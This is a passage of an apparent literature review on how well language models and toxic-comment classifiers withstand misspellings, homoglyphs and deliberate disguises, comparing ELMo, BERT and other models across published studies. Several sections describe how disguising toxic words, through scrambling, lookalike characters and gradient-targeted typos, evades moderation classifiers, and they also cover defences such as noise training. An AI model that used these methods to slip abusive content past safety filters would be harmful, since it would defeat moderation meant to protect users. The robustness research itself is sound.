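*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* shows how badly a character CNN can handle errors absent from its training text. The researchers trained a network with a character CNN to translate talks into English and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The network scored 34.8 on clean German text and 6.4 when every word had one keyboard error. The same kind of network, trained on German text with such errors, scored 33.3 on the misspelled text.

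A subword translation model fell from 34.2 to 0.6 in the same test. The character CNN therefore led it by about 6 points on misspelled text, while noise training added almost 27. The two models also differed in architecture and training text, so even those 6 points may not come from the input unit. On natural errors, taken from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing, the character CNN led by 3.3 points in German and trailed by 1.7 in Czech.

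The network's weights suggest how training changes a character CNN. If training gives every place in a six-character filter the same weights w, the filter's response becomes

response = b + w·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆),

which is the same for any order of the six letters. A network trained on fully scrambled words had moved towards this solution. Its weights varied much less from place to place than those of networks trained on keyboard or natural errors.

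The input layer still limited what training could achieve. The researchers also built a network that simply averages the vectors of a word's characters, so scrambling them has no effect. After training on German keyboard errors, this network scored 8.8 on them, while the character CNN scored 33.3.

### Disguised toxic comments

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, compared ELMo and BERT at flagging toxic comments, using two datasets. Jigsaw 2018 contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them toxic, and OffensEval 2019 contains tweets, about a third of them offensive.

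Their adversary has no access to the classifier. To find words worth disguising, they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a weight, on 1.8 million other labelled comments. The 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity became the adversary's lexicon. The attack then gives each lexicon word in a test comment one of three disguises, chosen at random:

- Scrambling shuffles the inner letters in groups of three and leaves the first and last letters in place.
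- Homoglyph substitution gives each letter a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lookalike from another alphabet.
- Near-neighbour replacement swaps the word for the closest different entry in a vocabulary, as measured by Levenshtein distance.

The attack also copies runs of harmless words from the comment and adds them to the end as distractors, which dilute the toxic part without hiding it. The adversary chooses which words to alter but leaves the new spellings largely to chance, so the edits are partly targeted and partly random.

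Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 comments, each seeing either the original or the altered version of a comment. Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in ratings between the two versions.

The fastText and ELMo classifiers passed their embeddings to an LSTM, and ELMo's own network stayed frozen, while BERT was fine-tuned. The table shows recall, the share of toxic comments that each classifier flagged, before and after the full attack. "Lost" is the fall as a percentage of the original recall.

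| Classifier | Jigsaw recall | Lost | OffensEval recall | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% → 34.4% | 58.2% | 62.1% → 24.6% | 60.4% |
| fastText | 90.2% → 48.5% | 46.2% | 63.3% → 35.0% | 44.7% |
| ELMo | 88.7% → 56.9% | 35.9% | 59.6% → 35.0% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 91.4% → 59.7% | 34.7% | 72.1% → 34.2% | 52.6% |

ELMo and BERT lost almost the same share of their recall on Jigsaw. On OffensEval, BERT lost more, but mostly because its recall had started higher. The recall figures suggest that about 240 of the 860 test tweets were offensive. If so, ELMo flagged only two more of them than BERT did when they were disguised. ELMo's character input did not give it the consistent advantage that Moradi and Samwald later found with random errors.

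Recall also depends on how high a comment must score to be flagged. AUC doesn't, because it is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On disguised Jigsaw comments, fastText had an AUC of 0.905, BERT 0.901 and ELMo 0.880. On disguised OffensEval tweets, the figures were 0.755, 0.734 and 0.725. So fastText was slightly better than BERT and ELMo at telling disguised toxic comments from harmless ones, even though its recall on Jigsaw was lower. Disguising the comments lowered BERT's AUC less than ELMo's on Jigsaw but more on OffensEval, so which of those two is more robust depends on the dataset by this measure too.

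These figures combine disguised words with distractors, and Kurita and colleagues did not test ELMo on disguised words alone. BERT lost 33.4 per cent of its Jigsaw recall to disguised words alone and 3.6 per cent to distractors alone. Another of their classifiers, which used an LSTM as ELMo's did, lost 9.4 per cent to distractors. If ELMo's classifier was similarly sensitive to distractors, it may have lost less than BERT to the disguised words.

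### A character CNN that learns to restore words

Kurita and colleagues then built the contextual denoising autoencoder (CDAE), a model whose training does reward tolerance of misspellings. It uses ELMo's character CNN, followed by a small six-layer Transformer. During training, they disguised 70 per cent of the words in each text, hid about another 10 per cent, and had the network predict the original word at every position.

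Unlike ELMo's objective, this one trains the model to output "wonderful" for both "wonderful" and "wondwrful", which pulls their vectors together. The surrounding words help when a disguise is itself a real word, such as "duck", which can be a bird or a disguised obscenity.

The next table compares the CDAE with ELMo and BERT under the full attack, when the classifiers themselves had trained only on clean comments.

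| Model | Jigsaw recall lost | Jigsaw AUC | OffensEval recall lost | OffensEval AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 35.9% | 0.880 | 41.3% | 0.725 |
| BERT | 33.9% | 0.901 | 52.6% | 0.734 |
| CDAE | 33.2% | 0.918 | 47.7% | 0.747 |

(BERT's recall on disguised Jigsaw comments is 59.7 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 60.4 in another. The second figure gives the loss of 33.9 per cent shown here.)

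Kurita and colleagues conclude from the Jigsaw recall figures that a character CNN needs explicit training on noise to be robust. The evidence is thin, because the CDAE's drop in recall was less than three percentage points smaller than ELMo's on Jigsaw and more than six points larger on OffensEval. The AUC results support their conclusion better, since the CDAE scored higher than ELMo on both datasets.

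Even that advantage may not come from noise training. The CDAE uses Transformer layers where ELMo uses LSTMs, and it was trained partly on the 1.8 million comments that supplied the adversary's lexicon, so its training data contained far more abusive language than ELMo's. Kurita and colleagues also combined its vectors with fastText's, because this worked better than using the CDAE alone. On disguised tweets, fastText by itself had a higher AUC than the combination, 0.755 against 0.747. A fair test would compare the CDAE with an identical network trained on the same text without disguises, but the paper doesn't include one.

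### Training the classifiers on disguised comments

A simpler defence is to apply the attack to the classifier's training comments, without changing the embeddings. Kurita and colleagues tried this with all five models. The table gives recall under the full attack, first after training on clean comments and then after training on disguised ones.

| Classifier | Jigsaw | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|
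| Logistic regression | 34.4% → 63.2% | 24.6% → 40.8% |
| fastText | 48.5% → 64.3% | 35.0% → 54.0% |
| ELMo | 56.9% → 69.6% | 35.0% → 57.9% |
| BERT | 60.4% → 76.5% | 34.2% → 44.6% |
| CDAE | 59.7% → 73.3% | 38.8% → 59.6% |

This is much better support for the value of noise training. Every model gained at least 10 points from it, while ELMo and BERT had started within four points of each other on both datasets. After noise training, even the logistic regression had higher recall than an ELMo or BERT classifier trained on clean comments. The logistic regression cannot relate one spelling to another, so it must have learned particular disguised spellings that appeared in both the training and test comments.

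Some of the gain came from flagging more comments, including harmless ones. On disguised Jigsaw comments, BERT's F1, which also accounts for false alarms, rose only from 0.596 to 0.614. But its AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.940, so BERT also got better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

On disguised words alone, the CDAE's recall after clean training was 3.4 points higher than BERT's on Jigsaw and 4.1 points higher on OffensEval. After both classifiers trained on disguised words, its lead fell to 0.9 points on Jigsaw and 0.4 on OffensEval. Noise training had removed most of BERT's disadvantage, even though BERT still took in WordPiece tokens.

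Kurita and colleagues instead argue that the embeddings themselves have to be robust, because the models most vulnerable before noise training tended to do poorly afterwards too. The logistic regression and fastText fit this pattern on Jigsaw. The pattern is weaker on OffensEval, where ELMo and fastText had the same recall before noise training and BERT had almost the same, but afterwards the three differed by up to 13 points.

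The defence also assumes that the adversary's vocabulary and disguises are known in advance. The disguised training comments were made with the same lexicon and the same three disguises as the test comments, and a real adversary could change both. Training the CDAE requires knowing only the kinds of disguise, because it involves disguising both toxic and non-toxic words.

### Subword models trained on noise

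Ma and colleagues' work on CharBERT separates the effects of noise training and character input more cleanly. They compared CharBERT, which combines the two, with an ordinary BERT and a BERT further pretrained on noisy text. The scores are accuracy for the first task and F1 for the other two, on clean and then on misspelled text.

| Task | BERT | BERT with noise training | CharBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
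| Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.7 → 63.4 | 90.8 → 75.8 | 91.7 → 80.1 |
| Named-entity recognition | 91.2 → 60.8 | 90.7 → 71.5 | 91.8 → 76.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 76.3 → 50.1 | 76.6 → 52.4 | 78.6 → 56.3 |

On the first task, CharBERT scored 16.7 points higher than BERT on misspelled text, and a model trained on noise without the character channel gained 12.4 of those points. That model gained 10.7 of CharBERT's 15.4 points on named-entity recognition, but only 2.3 of 6.2 on the third task. Ma and colleagues also gave CharBERT a separate training task and about 5 million more parameters, so the remaining points are not all due to character input. The test errors resembled the training errors, which favours both noise-trained models.

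More recent work on Korean found even larger gains. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects the tricks that Korean speakers use to disguise text online. Some replace letters with others that sound or look alike, as in the English "krazy kat" for "crazy cat". Others mix in foreign scripts, reorder syllables or insert symbols. Each disguised sentence in the dataset combines two to four kinds of trick.

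After fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, the multilingual subword model XLM-R had an F1 of 95.1 on ordinary text and 53.7 on disguised text. After fine-tuning on disguised sentences, it scored 96.3 on ordinary text and 89.6 on disguised text. So a subword model can learn to handle heavily altered spelling without changing its input unit, at least when training and test disguises follow the same rules. Small models trained this way came close to, and sometimes beat, GPT-4.1, a much larger general-purpose model that was given five examples.

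The models still differed after noise training. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on English Reddit posts, rose only from 65.9 to 71.7 on disguised Korean. It scored just 77.2 on ordinary Korean after the same training, so its low score on disguised Korean was probably due mainly to the language rather than the spellings.

Training also cannot recover everything from damaged text. Sperduti and Moreo's small BERT, trained on words with sorted inner letters, could learn them partly because sorting only the inner letters makes few words identical, about 0.12 per cent of distinct words in a large collection of British English. They also trained a model on words with all their letters sorted, which makes "listen" and "silent" the same. Its average score was 69.4 after the normal amount of training and, unlike the first model's, did not improve with four times as much training.

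The input unit also has an independent effect. In the test by El Boukkouri and colleagues, CharacterBERT still outperformed BERT after both had trained on misspellings. Tang and colleagues found PIXEL more robust than BERT when neither had been fine-tuned on typos.

### Errors that the training did not include

If models learn to tolerate errors by training on them, errors of a kind they haven't trained on should still hurt their performance. The French results in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* closely match this prediction. Each row of the table shows the same character CNN trained on a different version of the text, each column is a different test, and the figures are BLEU scores.

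| Training text | Clean | Fully scrambled | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Fully scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error helped a great deal with that kind but did not help with the other two, and sometimes made performance on them worse. The network trained on scrambled words scored 3.1 on keyboard errors, less than half the score of the network trained on clean text. Training on a mixture of all three gave good results on each, though slightly worse than training on that kind alone.

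The high score for natural errors may overstate what the network learned. The errors in the training and test text came from the same list, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the network could have memorized many of them.

Developers can generate artificial errors without limit but rarely have enough real ones, so the failure of artificial errors to prepare a model for natural ones is a serious practical problem. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that a better choice of artificial errors can help. They also used a character CNN, followed by a Transformer. In training, they left 60 per cent of words unchanged and gave the rest a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, in equal shares. They drew new errors for each pass through the text so that the network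 could not memorize a fixed set.

In tests on natural errors, which affected up to 39 per cent of the German words, noise training raised the German score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the 21.7 points lost to the errors. It recovered 28 per cent of the loss in French and 21 per cent in Czech.

Deletions were the most useful kind of training error. Leaving them out of the mixture lowered the German score from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. This makes sense because missing letters made up about a third of a small sample of natural German errors in the earlier study, though that study's artificial errors never removed a letter.

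Karpukhin and colleagues think the earlier training on artificial errors failed because it lacked deletions and insertions. That is probably only part of the reason. Training on swaps alone improved their German score on natural errors by 1.6 points but lowered the score by 0.7 in the earlier study. The error type was the same, so something else must also have differed, perhaps the share of words left intact or whether each training pass used new errors.

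The method did not help on Reddit posts, where scores changed by half a point in either direction. These posts differ from edited text mainly in slang, new names, emoticons and deliberate shortenings, such as "catho" for the French "catholique". Random one-letter errors don't resemble these differences, and Reddit users do not misspell words especially often.

In classifiers too, robustness gained from training on noise fails to transfer. Pruthi and colleagues' adversarially trained models did not generalize to attacks on new words, and Tao and colleagues found that training BERT on random character errors helped only with character noise. A popular shortcut is to add small disturbances to a model's input vectors during training instead of altering the text, and *Small Data, Big Noise* suggests why this fails on misspellings. The disturbances cover most word substitutions, because the new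 word's vector usually lies near the old one. But deleting a letter can replace all of a word's tokens and move its vector far outside the range the disturbances cover, so the training must also include misspelled text.

### The cost on clean text

Noise training can lower accuracy on correctly spelled text. After training on the full attack, Kurita and colleagues' BERT fell from an F1 of 0.685 to 0.653 on clean Jigsaw comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 on clean tweets. (The paper also lists an 11.4 per cent fall in BERT's recall on clean tweets, but its own figures show a rise from 72.1 to 73.9 per cent.)

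How much training on noise lowers scores on clean text seems to depend partly on how much clean text remains in the training data. The French character CNN, which trained on noisy text alone, lost 5.5 points on clean text with the mixture of errors and 13.7 points with natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact, and their scores on clean text fell by at most 0.7 points in any language. Lee and colleagues' classifiers, however, scored slightly better on ordinary sentences after training only on disguised ones. Each original sentence had three disguised versions, so the extra variety may have helped.

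Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how much of the incoming text is misspelled. Suppose that noise training costs c points on clean text and gains g points on noisy text. If a share q of texts is noisy, it pays when

q·g > (1 − q)·c, or q > c / (c + g).

On named-entity recognition, noise training lowers the F1 score of Ma and colleagues' BERT by about 0.6 points on clean text and raises it by about 10.7 on misspelled text, so it raises the overall score once roughly one text in 20 is as badly misspelled as their test set. For Kurita and colleagues' BERT, the threshold is about 33 per cent of tweets and 64 per cent of Jigsaw comments. These figures are rough because F1 scores don't average exactly. Even so, a moderator who cares about false alarms as much as missed insults would have little reason to use this form of noise training on Jigsaw. One who mainly wants to catch disguised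 insults might still choose it.

With ordinary misspellings, training on noise starts to help at a lower error rate. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used collections of corrected writing to estimate how often people make each kind of error, then generated training noise at those rates. In translation, named-entity recognition and grammatical analysis, noise-trained models began to outperform clean-trained ones when about 5 per cent of words contained errors, or at an even lower rate. In Karpukhin and colleagues' German test, this happened at about 2 per cent.

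Náplava and colleagues also tested translation on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into an online service, with their errors left in. The model trained on clean text scored 43.3 on these sentences and 50.9 on corrected versions. Noise training raised the first score to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss caused by users' errors, and lowered the second slightly, to 50.5. When they varied the amount of training noise for Czech grammatical analysis, they got the best results with noise close to the writers' own error rate.

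## Whether accidental typos and deliberate disguises rank the models alike

If a model tolerates misspellings because it can use the letters that survive, ELMo should lose less accuracy than BERT to both accidental typos and deliberate disguises. But if robustness depends on how many misspellings an adversary can choose from, ELMo's advantage should shrink or vanish when an adversary chooses them, because every spelling is a distinct input to ELMo, just as it is to BERT. Each explanation could be right about a different kind of noise, in which case the ranking of the two models should change with the kind of noise.

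Someone disguising a message alters the words that matter, whereas accidental typos can occur in any word. A disguise can also use thousands of characters beyond the ordinary letters that a typist produces.

### Where the errors fall

To find the words that mattered most to BERT, Sun and colleagues computed a gradient for each token,

G(wᵢ) = ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the token's vector and L is the model's error. They treated the word containing the token with the largest gradient as the most informative.

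They then tried six kinds of typo on that word: inserting a character or space, deleting a character, swapping two neighbouring characters, hitting a wrong key, spelling the word by sound ("agg" for "egg"), and using a common misspelling from Wikipedia's list. They kept the most damaging result and repeated the process up to ten times per sentence. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews, which was 92.9 per cent without typos.

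| Typos | In the most informative words | In random words | In the least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

Ten typos in the least informative words did less harm than one in the most informative word. Accuracy in the first column stops falling because the procedure keeps choosing words it has already misspelled, so typos in random words eventually do more harm.

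Sun and colleagues chose their typos using the model's weights and the correct label, which no typist has, though they present the typos as natural and each one looks like a plausible slip. The first column therefore measures something close to the worst case, whereas the random errors of Kumar and colleagues and of Moradi and Samwald measure an average. If a typo in word i lowers accuracy by dᵢ points, a random typo lowers it by the average of the dᵢ and a well-aimed one by the largest.

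The average loss can still be high. Film-review sentences have about 18 words, so if only one word per sentence mattered, the loss from a typo in a random word would be about 24/18, or 1.3 points. The measured loss was 6.8 points. Some of the difference comes from picking the worst of several typos, but several words per sentence probably matter. Random typos can therefore be a problem for BERT without any adversary, if there are enough of them. Kumar and colleagues' lowest noise rate misspells nearly a quarter of five-letter words, which gives an informative word a good chance of being hit. Náplava and colleagues point out that researchers had been setting such rates arbitrarily, so the loss in a random test is a poor guide to the loss on real text.

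Position mattered less in question answering. Sun and colleagues put one typo in each SQuAD question. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 80.4 per cent to 23.6 with the typo in the most informative word, 35.6 in a random word and 41.8 in the least informative. Questions are short, so a model may need most of the words in them.

People noticed different typos from the ones that hurt BERT. Ten volunteers had three seconds to look for typos in each of 100 sentences. When each sentence had five typos, they spotted an error in about 46 sentences if the typos were in random words but only 19 if they were in the most informative ones. Typos in frequent words such as "it" seem easier to notice. The procedure that targeted informative words also tended to return to the same words, which may have left fewer misspelled words to notice.

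Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, compared random and targeted errors on two older classifiers, fastText and an LSTM. They ranked words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence from how the prediction changes across many altered copies of a text. Targeted errors did more damage in most cases, but deleting the top-ranked word lowered fastText's accuracy on film-review sentences only from 86.7 per cent to about 85. BERT lost far more, 24 points, to a single typo. The two tests used different models and ranked words differently, but a typo can also replace a word with misleading tokens, which a deletion can't do.

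### Does aiming the typos change the ranking?

Sun and colleagues also gave their misspelled reviews to two classifiers built on GloVe, a table with one fixed vector per word. One of the classifiers also used character n-grams.

| Classifier | No typos | One typo | Five typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.9% | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| GloVe | 85.4% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| GloVe with character n-grams | 85.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |

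(The paper gives BERT's accuracy after one typo as 70.3 per cent here and 69.0 elsewhere.)

BERT went from first place to last, but the comparison is biased against BERT because the procedure picked each typo for its effect on that model. A fair test would choose typos separately for each classifier. Sun and colleagues also conclude that character information made the GloVe classifier more robust, but its lead grew only from 0.3 points without typos to 0.8 with one typo and 0.6 with five.

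Nobody seems to have attacked ELMo with typos in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), which compares random grammatical errors with worst-case ones. Random errors changed between 2 and 10 per cent of the models' answers. Attacks that searched for the most harmful errors succeeded on average 33.1 per cent of the time against ELMo, 26.0 against BERT and 20.3 against RoBERTa. But a grammatical error such as a wrong verb form usually leaves every word correctly spelled, so ELMo's character CNN could give it little advantage in this test.

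Targeted character edits can be much more effective against BERT than targeted word substitutions. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, used the model's attention scores to choose which words to alter. On one dataset, their character edits succeeded 73.1 per cent of the time, while their word-level attacks succeeded at most 8.5 per cent of the time. On another, the figures were 93.5 and 60.3 per cent.

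### Accidental errors with both models frozen

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, compared ELMo and BERT on accidental errors better than Moradi and Samwald did. They froze both models and fed their vectors into the same kind of LSTM, which learned to find names in English news. They used the smaller BERT, which is close to ELMo in size.

They tested three kinds of realistic error. To imitate a scanned document, they altered characters as often as Tesseract, a text-recognition program, confuses them. They also replaced words with human misspellings from two published lists, wherever a list included the word. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on clean text.

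| Embedding | Clean | Scanning errors | Misspellings, first list | Misspellings, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 92.2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 88.6 |
| BERT | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 |
| GloVe with a small character network | 90.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 87.1 |
| FLAIR with GloVe | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 87.6 |

ELMo lost fewer points than BERT to all three kinds of error (19.3, 21.2 and 3.6, compared with 22.7, 25.3 and 5.8). ELMo started with the higher score, so a low starting point can't explain its smaller losses. The usual mismatch between a frozen ELMo and a fine-tuned BERT can't explain them either, although freezing may suit ELMo better.

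The other two rows suggest that ELMo's use of characters matters more than its other features. The GloVe model learned its character vectors only from the labelled news stories, without pretraining, yet it lost slightly less than ELMo to each of the three kinds of error. FLAIR, which runs an LSTM over the characters of the whole sentence, lost the least to scanning errors and the first list. All three character-based models lost less than BERT in every test. These results fit the explanation based on surviving letters, but they come from one task, in which capital letters and familiar name endings carry much of the information.

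### Lookalike characters

Disguises that use lookalike characters are a harder test, because the surviving letters may be few and the new characters unfamiliar. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* introduced VIPER, a program that replaces each character of a text with probability p, independently of the others, by one of up to 20 lookalikes. The researchers found lookalikes in three ways:

- They drew each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and compared the resulting lists of 576 numbers.
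- They matched the official Unicode descriptions, so that "Latin small letter a with grave" counts as a lookalike of "Latin small letter a". This sometimes produces a poor match, such as the Cyrillic и for i.
- They picked one accented version of each letter by hand, such as ĉ for c.

They used the second and third sets to attack models. Placement was random, so VIPER needs no knowledge of the model.

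Six people tried to write out the original sentences. They got 75 per cent of sentences exactly right with the hand-picked accents, compared with 72.5 per cent for unaltered sentences. Their mistakes on the unaltered sentences were mostly misspellings and wrong quotation marks. Even when VIPER was set to replace 80 per cent of characters, they recovered at least 93 per cent of all characters, whichever character set it used.

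The models converted spelling to pronunciation, labelled each word's part of speech, grouped words into phrases, and flagged toxic comments. All but the pronunciation model used a version of ELMo. When VIPER replaced 40 per cent of characters, part-of-speech tagging kept less than 60 per cent of its accuracy on clean text, and phrase grouping did worse. The largest drop on any task was 82 per cent.

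Toxic-comment classification lost 30 per cent of its clean score only when VIPER replaced 90 per cent of characters, which made it seem to hold up best. That loss is severe, though, because the score was AUC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUC, so no classifier could lose much more than half.

ELMo's character input gave no obvious protection. A tagger built on hand-designed features, another that relied mostly on whole words, and a fastText toxicity classifier declined at similar rates. The models also did about equally badly on the hand-picked accents and the more varied lookalike characters, though people found the accents much easier.

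Even random disguises worked partly by altering important words. When VIPER replaced a tenth of the characters, 24.1 per cent of toxic comments got a lower toxicity score, while 3.2 per cent of harmless comments got a higher one. In 55 per cent of the successful cases, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms.

### Giving ELMo the shapes of letters

The version of ELMo in these tests learned a separate vector for each of 30,000 characters. These vectors captured almost nothing about which characters look alike. The nearest neighbours of "e" were mostly unrelated characters, many of them Chinese.

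The researchers therefore trained a second version, VELMo, in which each character's vector was fixed as its 576-pixel image. To compare the two versions, they disguised 1,000 comments and checked whether each original's vector was more similar to that of its disguised version or of a random undisguised comment. The table gives the share of originals that were more similar to their disguised versions.

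| Characters replaced | Learned vectors | Image vectors (VELMo) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 20% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 38% | 81% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |

With 40 per cent of characters replaced, ordinary ELMo usually represented a comment as more similar to a random comment than to its own disguised version. VELMo did far better on this test, but this brought little benefit on the tasks themselves. Image vectors helped a great deal with pronunciation, where the model used them directly, but slightly lowered scores for part-of-speech tagging and phrase grouping. The researchers suggest that ELMo's later layers dampened the effect. The image vectors helped with those two tasks only when the researchers also trained the taggers on disguised text. With half of the characters replaced, image vectors and this training together recovered about 20 points of part-of-speech accuracy, compared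 with 12 for the training alone.

### What one lookalike does to ELMo and BERT

The version of ELMo that most people used reads text as UTF-8 bytes and has no separate vector for each character. A lookalike character usually takes two or three bytes. The letter "a" is byte 97, while "á" is byte 195 followed by byte 161. Byte 161 is also the second half of "š" and of the Cyrillic letter "С", and nothing in the bytes for "á" links it to "a". ELMo was trained on English text, where such bytes are rare, so it had little chance to learn what they represent.

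Still, a single lookalike leaves as much of the word intact as an ordinary wrong letter. If "é" replaces the "e" in "wonderful", six of the nine original three-character windows survive. Disguises do more damage mainly when a text contains many of them. If 40 per cent of letters change at random, only 22 per cent of three-character windows and 3 per cent of seven-character windows survive.

With BERT, the result depends on the character and on the version of the model:

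- The uncased version strips accents before it looks anything up, so "wondérful" becomes "wonderful" and the disguise has no effect.
- BERT's vocabulary includes single letters from some other alphabets, such as Greek and Cyrillic. One of these inside a word breaks it into fragments, much as a typo does.
- If the vocabulary lacks the character altogether, the whole word becomes the unknown-word token, including all the letters that were correct.

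A test that uses only accents would therefore favour uncased BERT over ELMo, while one that uses rare symbols should favour ELMo, at least when each word contains only one such symbol. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* did not include BERT, so no one has compared the two models on its hand-picked accents.

### ELMo and BERT with the same homoglyphs

*Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) gives a fuller version of the homoglyph test that compared ELMo and BERT on question answering, including error counts. Two people couldn't tell the disguised passages from the originals. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a quarter of the words with others that have similar vectors.

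| Errors on SQuAD | ELMo system | BERT (large, cased) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 3,732 | 1,732 |
| Words replaced | 5,039 | 2,981 |
| Homoglyphs | 7,879 | 4,028 |

BERT made fewer errors than the ELMo system before the text was damaged, but it was also more robust to homoglyphs, which added 2,296 errors for BERT and 4,147 for ELMo. If the test used SQuAD's standard development set of 10,570 questions, ELMo lost 61 per cent of its correct answers and BERT 26 per cent. Replacing words added almost the same number of errors for both, 1,307 for ELMo and 1,249 for BERT, so BERT's advantage was much larger for homoglyphs than for replaced words.

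This is the opposite of what happened with scanning errors and human misspellings. Accent stripping can't be the reason, since this was the cased version of BERT. But BERT was the larger model and had a different network for locating answers. Question answering may also be a special case, because the undisguised answer stood out as clean text in a damaged passage. BERT may have been better at exploiting that clue, which a toxic comment doesn't offer.

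### Newer tests of disguised text

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested only RoBERTa on ten kinds of character noise, so their results can't rank embeddings, but they do show how differently one model responds to accidental typos and deliberate disguises. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with a fifth of the words attacked, and its AUC for detecting toxic comments, with four-fifths of the words attacked.

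| Noise | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.93 |
| Respelling by sound | 87.4% | 0.91 |
| Human misspellings | 78.4% | 0.90 |
| Keyboard errors | 76.9% | 0.84 |
| Symbols inserted into words | 76.0% | 0.66 |
| Lookalike characters | 53.1% | 0.48 |

RoBERTa handled human misspellings in toxic comments well, perhaps because the comments it was trained on already contained many of them. It did no better than guessing on text with lookalike characters.

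Eger and Benz warn that the ten attacks aren't directly comparable because some change more characters than others. They found that damage rose roughly in line with the number of characters changed. Some of their lookalike characters also resemble the wrong letter. For instance, "harmless" became something like "häruplēs", which is harder to read than a word with only accents added.

Eger and Benz attribute the harm partly to characters outside RoBERTa's vocabulary. That can't be quite right, because RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character as bytes. A more likely cause is that the tokenizer breaks disguised words into many byte fragments that were rare in training. This also lengthens the input, and they note that the end of a long text may then be cut off.

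Later evaluations have mostly dropped ELMo, but subword classifiers still have trouble with disguises. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text flagged every unaltered sample but only 59 per cent of those with a fifth of their characters replaced by homoglyphs. Replacing more characters made almost no further difference. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that still failed mainly on disguised text, such as text with spaces inside words, or with homoglyphs or digits in place of letters. Using digits lowered its average F1 from 0.496 to 0.415, even though its training data had included that disguise. The Korean classifiers of Lee and colleagues also did badly on disguised text until they had trained on it.

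### The ranking for each kind of noise

The ranking of ELMo and BERT changes with the noise, but whether the error is accidental or deliberate does not fully explain the change. ELMo lost less when most letters remained and the wrong ones were ordinary letters. BERT lost less in the one test with large numbers of homoglyphs, but these were not chosen to fool either model, so the number of choices open to an adversary cannot explain its advantage. In Kurita and colleagues' test, an adversary chose which words to disguise, and which model lost less depended on the dataset.

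The claim that an adversary's choice of misspellings would cancel ELMo's advantage therefore remains untested. Testing it would require an experiment that searches separately for the misspelling that most harms each model.

| Noise | Who places it | Which lost less | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typing error per text | Chance | ELMo, on five tasks | Moradi and Samwald |
| Scanning errors and human misspellings | Chance | ELMo, on names in news | Namysl and colleagues |
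| Homoglyphs in a quarter of characters | Chance | BERT, on question answering | Wu and colleagues |
| Varied lookalikes and accents | Chance | No comparison (ELMo only) | *Text Processing Like Humans Do* |
| Disguised toxic words | An adversary picks the words, chance the spelling | BERT by a little on Wikipedia comments, ELMo on tweets | Kurita and colleagues |
| Typos in the most informative words | An adversary with the model's weights | No comparison (BERT only) | Sun and colleagues |
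| The worst typo a search can find | An adversary who can test each attempt | No comparison (BERT only) | Pruthi and colleagues |
| The worst homoglyphs a search can find | An adversary who can test each attempt | No comparison | None |

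## Whether the tokenizer or the training explains the differences

ELMo and BERT differ in input layer, architecture, size and training. When BERT loses more accuracy than ELMo to scanning errors, or less to homoglyphs, any of these differences could be the cause. To find out which, researchers need to compare models that differ in fewer ways. CharacterBERT, which put ELMo's input layer into BERT, was an early attempt at this, though it also changed what the model learned to predict.

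Two recent projects use larger groups of models. Tao and colleagues applied the same noise to models with different tokenizers, then changed the models' training. *TokSuite* trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Neither tested ELMo, so their results are more informative about BERT and its successors than about the original comparison.

### Nine embedding models and two kinds of noise

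Tao and colleagues began with nine public models that turn a sentence into a single vector and have between 23 million and 335 million parameters. In one test they replaced a share ε (the noise rate) of the characters with random ones, and in another they deleted the same share of the words.

Their main task was STS-B, which compares a model's similarity ratings with people's. In the decay curve they fitted, A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A), A was about 1 for all nine models, which leaves

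retention(ε) = e^(−kε),

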